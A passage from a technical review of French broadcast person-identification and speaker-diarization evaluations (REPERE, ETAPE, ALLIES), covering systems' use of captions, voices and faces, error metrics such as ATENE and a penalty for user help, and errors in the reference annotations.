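Favre and colleagues tested whether the gaps between consortia were statistically significant by randomly swapping PERCOL's answers with a competitor's and checking how often a gap of the same size appeared. PERCOL's 5.1-point gap behind the best supervised system was significant (p = 0.026), but its 3.4-point gap behind the best unsupervised one was not (p = 0.433). B's 1.7-point lead over C in the main supervised task is therefore weak evidence that B's system was better. Favre and colleagues also give PERCOL's error rates as 38.6% and 45.7%, both higher than any in the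 corresponding official results, and don't explain the difference.

### Why faces were harder than voices

Usually only one person speaks at a time, but several can be visible. A face may be small, badly lit, partly hidden or turned away. The task required systems to identify people even when they had their backs to the camera. In the parliamentary programme, systems were expected to name well-known politicians sitting behind the speaker.

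Béchet, Bendris and colleagues (2015), in *Identification de personnes dans des flux multimédia*, examined how often face models could not work in five of the programmes. In their table, faces are turned in 9.3% of appearances and heads are small in 14.2%, although the total given in their text is only about 10%. In Gay's thesis (2015), *Segmentation et identification audiovisuelle de personnes dans des journaux télévisés*, the main obstacles to grouping images of the same face are changes of pose in the studio and of lighting in outside reports.

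Correctly identifying the speaker doesn't establish who is visible, because the camera may show someone listening, or a report may have a journalist's voice over pictures of other people. *Multimodal understanding for person recognition in video broadcasts* (Bechet, Bendris and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier study of a talk show in which speakers were visible only 60% of the time and, on average, people were talking for only 30% of the time their faces were on screen.

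### Why displayed names were the best clue

News programmes and debates often introduce people with a caption giving their name and job. Captions have regular positions and clear lettering, so software can read them reliably. Poignant and colleagues extracted 98.1% of the names in captions, and 98.5% of the names they extracted were correct. For spoken names the figures were 50% and 73.5%. Speech recognisers often get proper names wrong, and people may say only a first name or surname.

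To compare the two sources, Poignant and colleagues took each person in the 24-hour training set and calculated in what share of that person's programmes the name was available. The averages were as follows:

| Source of names | Visible people (%) | Speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken names, human annotation | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| Spoken names, automatic extraction | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| Displayed names, human annotation | 44.0 | 60.5 |
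| Displayed names, automatic extraction | 49.5 | 73.5 |

Automatic extraction of displayed names beat the human annotation only because the programs, unlike the annotators, processed every frame. With perfect transcripts, spoken names would have covered more of the visible people than displayed names did, but speech recognition errors removed that advantage.

Displayed names are also easier to connect to a person. A caption normally refers to someone on screen at that moment, while a spoken name may refer to the previous speaker, the next one or someone who never appears. In the human annotations, 99.1% of displayed names belonged to a person visible at some point in the programme, compared with 60.3% of spoken names.

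Captions were least useful for identifying presenters and journalists, who made up only 15% of the speakers in the training set but 45% of the speaking time. Voice models suited them well, because the same people appeared regularly and developers could collect recordings in advance.

### What the 22% of unnamed people means

In the 2013 test set, 36 of the 162 people to find (22%) were not named in speech or on-screen text. Galibert and Kahn treat this as a hard lower limit on the error rate of an unsupervised system. However, EGER is calculated from appearances in frames, not from the number of people.

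Suppose ten people appear in a programme that never names two of them. If the unnamed two appear in one frame each and the other eight in ten frames each, a system that misses only the unnamed two has an EGER of 2/82, or about 2%. If the unnamed two appear in ten frames each and the others in one each, the EGER is 20/28, or about 71%. The true limit could therefore be well below or well above 22%.

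Systems could also find names outside the annotated sections, because the consortia received complete recordings and the organisers had annotated only parts of them. The PERCOL consortium also used lists of each programme's regular presenters and journalists, since it understood the 2013 rules to forbid only voice and face models.

SODA calculated a more practical limit for a system that relied on displayed names. Gay and colleagues kept their automatic detection of speech, faces and captions but assumed that the system then grouped and named people perfectly. The EGER on the 2013 test set was still 26.3%, mostly because of journalists speaking off camera, faces that the detector missed, and people in the background without a caption.

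### How PERCOL combined the clues

PERCOL's 2013 system identified speakers first and then used the results to help name faces. Favre and colleagues describe three main steps:

1. **Collect possible names.** The system read captions and corrected them with a large database of people. For example, it could match the misread "CAHUZAO" to the politician Jérôme Cahuzac. It also searched the speech for likely names and, in the supervised condition, compared voices with models of 345 people.
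2. **Name the speakers.** After speaker diarization, the system gave each displayed name to the turn that overlapped with it longest, and accepted a voice model's answer if the score was high enough. It then extended the names to unnamed turns with the same speaker label.
3. **Name the faces.** If a caption appeared with only one face, that face received the name. With several faces, the system looked for the match that best fitted all the shots containing that caption. It extended names to other shots by comparing the colours of people's upper bodies, including their clothes. Any face still without a name received the name of the person speaking at that moment.

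The system applied rules for particular programmes after naming the speakers and again after naming the faces. In the debate *Pile et Face*, for example, a small image of one politician usually meant that the other was also in the picture, so the system added the second name.

The last resort in step 3 supplied about half of the face names on the LCP programmes, excluding the parliamentary questions, and was right 67.8% of the time in the supervised condition. Names taken directly from captions were right 98.5% of the time but made up only 12.7% of the total. PERCOL accepted the less reliable names because EGER rewarded guesses.

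The other consortia combined the same clues differently. QCOMPERE used captions while grouping faces, and did not merge two groups with conflicting names. SODA first matched each voice to the face that appeared with it longest, then looked for a name for the pair.

### The 2014 campaign

No official report on the 2014 campaign appears to be public. ISLRN's *REPERE Evaluation Package* (2015) lists campaign results among the data package's contents, but the published scores come from participants. The campaign was open to outside teams, though the participants' papers mention only the three funded consortia.

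The test set had grown to about ten hours, taken from nine programmes. PERCOL came first, with an EGER of 28.9% using voice models and 35.5% without them. The rates were 18.7% and 30.9% for speakers alone, and 37.4% and 39.4% for visible people. The best supervised score in 2013 had been slightly lower, at 27.9%, but the new material seems to have been harder. When SODA repeated its calculation with perfect grouping and naming on the 2014 development set, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 34.6%.

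PERCOL's main addition was information about the scene, such as whether a shot showed the studio or a report, what roles the people in it had, and which studio camera had filmed it. Bechet and colleagues measured the effect on the 2014 test set:

| Information used | Speakers, EGER (%) | Visible people, EGER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice models | 35.2 | 72.6 |
| Displayed names | – | 80.5 |
| Displayed names and scene | 30.9 | 39.4 |
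| Voice models and displayed names | 21.2 | – |
| All three | 19.2 | 37.4 |

Scene information halved the error rate for visible people when the system otherwise relied only on names displayed on screen. A caption disappears after a few seconds, but guests in a debate normally stay in the same seats. If the system can identify which camera is in use, it can infer who is in the picture without recognising a face.

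This worked best in the three debates. In *Entre les lignes*, for example, a system based on camera positions had an error rate of 20.8% for visible people, compared with 36.1% for PERCOL's rule-based system. On the news programme *LCP Actu*, the camera-based system did worse, with 51.2% compared with 34.1%. The error rate of PERCOL's chosen system was still 62.2% in the parliamentary programme and 77.5% in the celebrity show. The camera-based method depends on the layout of a particular studio, so the scores for these recurring programmes probably overstate how well it would work on a new programme.

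## 2014 to 2026: new measures, the ALLIES evaluation and the data today

The last REPERE campaign took place in 2014, but researchers kept using the recordings and system outputs from these years. Those from ETAPE were especially useful for testing error measures, because five speech recognisers had transcribed the same programmes and seven named-entity systems had processed all the transcripts.

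### Does WER predict how well software finds names?

WER gives all errors the same weight, so a mistake in *Delanoë* counts the same as a mistake in *the*, although only the first is likely to stop a search engine from finding a person. Errors outside a name matter too, because an entity system uses the surrounding words as clues and may take a misrecognised word for a name. In *How to evaluate ASR output for named entity recognition?* (2015), Ben Jannet, Galibert and colleagues therefore proposed ATENE, a measure that estimates how much harder the entities are to find because of the recogniser's errors.

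ATENE relies on a simple statistical classifier. For a given position in the text, the classifier looks at the nearby words and gives a probability to each possible label, such as "a person's name starts here" or "no entity starts here". The margin shows how clearly the correct label wins:

M = P(correct label) − P(most likely wrong label)

Suppose that in the human transcript the correct label has a probability of 0.8 and the most likely wrong label has 0.1, so the margin is 0.7. In the automatic transcript, a recognition error changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5. The margin is now −0.1, a fall of 0.8. ATENE averages such changes over the starts and ends of all entities. It does a similar calculation for the text between entities, where errors can create false names, and combines the two averages into one score, where higher is worse.

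To test ATENE, the group ranked six transcripts of each ETAPE programme, one from each recogniser and one that combined them, by how well each entity system performed on them. It then checked how closely WER and ATENE reproduced these rankings. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.49 for WER, 0.61 for a version of WER restricted to the words in names, and up to 0.71 for ATENE.

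WER was therefore a mediocre guide to which transcript was best for this purpose. The evidence for ATENE is weaker than the gap suggests, because a ranking of six transcripts is coarse and the group had trained the classifier partly on ETAPE's own training data. The restricted WER also predicted one of the seven entity systems better than ATENE did. ATENE takes more work to use, because someone has to annotate the entities in the reference.

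The work was part of VERA, a 36-month project on speech recognition errors that brought LNE together with LIUM, LIMSI and a Paris phonetics laboratory. The project summary in ANR's *Advanced error analysis for speech recognition* gives the grant as €337,556 and explains why a single error rate is not enough. Archive search can still work with up to 30% of words wrong, unless the recogniser keeps missing an important name, but even 5% is too many for subtitles.

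### ALLIES: systems that learn on the job

ETAPE and REPERE tested each system at a single point in time, but a broadcaster uses a system for years. Over those years, presenters, recording equipment and audio compression change, and the system's accuracy tends to fall until a machine learning specialist retrains it. The European project ALLIES looked for ways to evaluate systems that keep themselves up to date. It ran from December 2017 to March 2022, according to LIUM's *Autonomous Lifelong Learning IntelligEnt Systems (ALLIES)*. LNE coordinated the evaluation with LIUM, Idiap and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona.

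Larcher and Galibert (2020), in *The ALLIES Evaluation Plan for Autonomous Speaker Diarization Systems*, set out two tasks. In both, a system receives programmes in order of broadcast and has to return its answer for one before it gets the next. It may adapt its models to everything it has already processed. In "diarization across time", it does this alone. In "lifelong learning diarization", it can also get help from a user in one of two ways:

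- **Active learning:** the system asks whether the same person is speaking at two given times, or where the speech segment around a given time begins and ends. The user stops answering when the budget for the programme runs out.
- **Interactive learning:** the user looks at the system's output and volunteers the correction that would reduce the DER most. The system tries again, and this continues until further corrections would cost more than they gain.

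The user is simulated by a program with access to the human reference, so every system gets help on the same terms. A real archivist would sometimes make mistakes or get tired, which the simulation does not model.

Teams in the lifelong task had to upload their software to BEAT, an online platform run by Idiap, instead of sending in its outputs. The platform kept the test data hidden and preserved old versions of its software environment. In principle, the organisers could therefore rerun the same system on new recordings, which Kahn had said was necessary to measure progress.

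### Charging for help

A system that asks about every second of a recording could reach a DER of almost zero, but the user would have done all the work. The plan therefore adds the cost of help to the error rate. It uses four scores, shown here with example values:

| Score | DER of | Example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| S_base | the system's first output | 20 |
| S_cor | the first output with the user's corrections inserted | 18 |
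| S_imp | the first output with the corrected passages made entirely wrong | 21 |
| S_adapt | the final output, after the system has learned from the corrections | 15 |

The penalised score is:

S_pen = S_adapt + (S_imp − S_cor)

In the example, S_pen is 15 + (21 − 18), or 18%. This is lower than the initial 20%, so the help improved the result even after the penalty.

The difference between S_imp and S_cor represents all the material the user dealt with, including parts the system already had right. Here it is 3 points, of which 2 were real errors and 1 was correct from the start. If the system had only inserted the corrections, S_adapt would be 18% and S_pen 21%, which is worse than with no help. To do better than with no help, the final DER has to be below 17%, so the system must also use the corrections to fix errors elsewhere in the programme.

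In *Evaluation of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2020), Prokopalo, Meignier and colleagues designed the penalty to work with other measures too. For BLEU, where higher is better, the expression in brackets becomes negative and lowers the score. In their example, a translation system's BLEU score rises from 25.81 to 32.25 after a user corrects one sentence. The penalty of 4.71 points reduces this to 27.54, which is still higher than the initial score.

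The penalty lets evaluators compare systems with different user interfaces, but it doesn't measure the time or effort a person spends. It also requires answers that can directly correct part of the output. If a user says only that a label is wrong, without giving the right one, S_cor can't be calculated.

Prokopalo and colleagues also considered forgetting. A system that adapts to this year's programmes may get worse at those from ten years ago, which matters to an archive but hardly at all to a company monitoring live news. They proposed testing each version of a system on recordings from different dates and weighting the scores by the user's needs. The 2020 diarization plan used a simpler average, weighted only by the length of each programme.

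### What the ALLIES tests found

The plan was to release results by July 2020 and hold a workshop that November. LIUM announced that the first teams had joined the diarization challenge, but its project news contains no ranking. The published results come mainly from the organisers' own systems.

Shamsi, Larcher and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lifelong Human Assisted Speaker Diarization*, tested three systems on 98 hours of annotated development recordings. Two grouped the voices step by step, one using i-vectors, an older numerical description of a voice, and the other using x-vectors, which a neural network produces. The third, VBxHMM, also used x-vectors, but with a statistical model of how speakers take turns. Each system asked the simulated user about its least certain groupings first and, in the version shown here, stopped as soon as the user confirmed it was right.

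| System | DER without help (%) | DER with help (%) | Questions per hour | DER with help, plus 4 seconds per question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-vectors | 17.24 | 15.66 | 9.8 | 16.75 |
| x-vectors | 16.19 | 14.75 | 9.2 | 15.77 |
| VBxHMM | 11.01 | 10.60 | 7.4 | 11.42 |

Help reduced the DER of all three systems, but the best one gained too little to justify the questions. Only 18% of VBxHMM's questions led to a correction, compared with 41% for the i-vector system. The group used a fixed penalty of four seconds per question instead of S_pen, but the evaluation plan assumes that a person needs to hear six seconds of audio to compare two voices. At six seconds per question, none of the three systems in the table would have had a net gain.

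Better questions could change this result, but they could not correct where speech began and ended. Even if the user had corrected every grouping, the DER would still have been about 9% for the two simpler systems and 7% for VBxHMM. The results show the value of corrections but not of lifelong learning, because each system returned to its original state after every programme.

A later experiment extended the questions to speakers who recur across programmes. *Active Correction for Incremental Speaker Diarization of a Collection* reports relative DER reductions from limited help on ALLIES data of up to 36.5% for single recordings and 33.29% for a collection.

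Translation systems were trained on texts from 1996 to 2013, then had to adapt to news articles arriving one at a time. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Lifelong Learning Machine Translation* (Barrault, Biesialska and colleagues, 2020) reports BLEU scores for two baseline systems, from the University of Sheffield and UPC. For each new article, these systems searched their training data for similar sentences and trained on them again.

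| System | English to French, before | English to French, after | English to German, before | English to German, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 25.7 | 26.4 | 15.6 | 15.5 |
| UPC | 26.2 | 26.4 | 14.7 | 15.1 |

The gains were at most 0.7 points, and Sheffield's German score fell slightly. All the scores were more than 10 points below those of systems that translated the same articles in a 2014 competition after training on much more data. Barrault and colleagues also prepared a method for choosing sentences to send to the simulated user, but they published no penalised scores, so neither task shows how S_pen would rank real competitors.

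### Errors in the human references

The ALLIES project merged the ESTER, ETAPE and REPERE recordings with new material. Shamsi and colleagues presented consistent speaker names across programmes as one of the corpus's main advantages. Two years later, Tahon, Larcher and colleagues (2024) reported in *ALLIES* that names had been spelled too inconsistently to test cross-show diarization. If the reference contains two spellings of one person's name, a system that correctly recognises the voice appears to have confused two people.

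For the 2024 release, they made the names consistent and used a speaker recogniser to look for mistakes within each recording. They left out overlapping speech and segments shorter than three seconds, then had the recogniser compare the remaining segments in pairs. Listeners checked a pair if its segments had the same speaker label in the reference but the recogniser rated the voices as very different, or if the labels differed but it rated the voices as very similar. In total, listeners checked 7,022 pairs from 267 recordings.

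The recogniser was usually right. Of the suspicious pairs labelled as one speaker in the reference, 99% came from two different people, while 69% of those labelled as different speakers came from the same person. One common cause of the labelling errors was an interpreter talking over a foreign guest, where the annotators had attributed the interpreter's words to the guest.

People checked only the pairs that already looked suspicious, and a single mislabelled segment can appear in many pairs, so these percentages don't mean that most of the reference was wrong. Tahon and colleagues give no separate figures for ETAPE or REPERE, so the number of errors in the old test sets remains unknown.

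The old diarization scores still contain some error from the references. A system would have lost points for correctly separating the guest from the interpreter and gained them for making the same mistake as the annotators. This error matters most when scores are close, as in REPERE's 2013 test, where 0.3 points separated consortia A and B. Correcting the labels is much less likely to erase the 19-point gap between A and C in cross-show diarization. ELDA distributes the submitted outputs, so researchers could rescore them against the corrected labels to check whether these gaps remain.

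### Comparing new scores with old ones

Tahon and colleagues also divided the recordings into new training and test sets and published baseline results. For the main test set, they had annotators check 35 recordings by hand and complete the transcripts. VBx, the method behind the best system in the 2022 experiment, achieved a DER of 13.7%, and a neural speech recogniser had a WER of 15.0%. In 2013, the best REPERE scores were a DER of 11.1% and a WER of 15.2%.

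It would be wrong to conclude that the technology had stood still for a decade:

| | REPERE, 2013 | ALLIES, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test recordings | 3 hours from seven television programmes | 18 hours of speech from 12 radio and television programmes |
| Tolerance at speaker boundaries | 250 milliseconds | None |
| Speaker labels | Original | Checked and corrected |
| Diarization systems | Built by the consortia for the campaign | Freely available, with no training on ALLIES data |

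Removing the tolerance raises the DER, and so does using a system that can't assign two speakers to the same moment. Such a system misses at least one person whenever people talk at once, which happens in 6.7% of the ALLIES test set. When the researchers gave VBx the exact locations of speech, its DER fell to 8.5%, which means that much of its error had come from speech detection. REPERE's transcription score excluded overlapping speech, whereas the ALLIES annotators took particular care to transcribe it.

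Overlap detection is still difficult too. The two ALLIES baselines reached F1 scores of 65% and 69% on the main test set, compared with the 59% that LIMSI and Orange reported on ETAPE's television programmes.

When Tahon and colleagues redivided the data, they ignored which campaign each recording came from, so the ALLIES training set may contain programmes from the original ETAPE and REPERE test sets. A model trained on it could score well on the 2013 test because its training data included the answers. To compare a new system with the old ones, researchers need to remove those recordings from its training data and use the original references and scoring rules.

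Even the treatment of pauses can change a score considerably. Transcription annotators often keep a whole sentence in one segment, while diarization annotators split it at short silences. Horiguchi, Tawara and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on recorded meetings in *Can We Really Repurpose Multi-Speaker ASR Corpus for Speaker Diarization?* They used the transcripts to locate the speech precisely, removed pauses of 200 milliseconds or more, and scored the result as if it were a system's output, with the original annotation as the reference. The DER was between 21% and 25% for English meetings and about 14% for Mandarin ones, although both annotations described the same speech.

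A tolerance at the boundaries hardly helped, because most of the disagreement came from pauses within segments. These figures show why a modern system may do badly on an older reference, though they can't be used to correct French broadcast scores. The 2020 ALLIES plan, for example, joined two segments from the same speaker if the silence between them was shorter than two seconds, so a system that correctly marked a one-second pause could lose points.

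The corpus is now available through ELRA, the European language resources association, and has grown to 1,176 recordings with about 500 hours of speech, according to LIUM's *Corpus*. Researchers have begun to annotate how people interrupt each other. One set of annotations covers 4,000 passages of overlapping speech and records the type of overlap and the speakers' emotions. Another covers 2,041 changes of speaker and notes whether the first person had reached a natural stopping point. This second set includes interruptions without overlap and smooth changes of speaker with some overlap, so a system that relied on overlap to find interruptions would make both kinds of error, even if it detected overlap perfectly.
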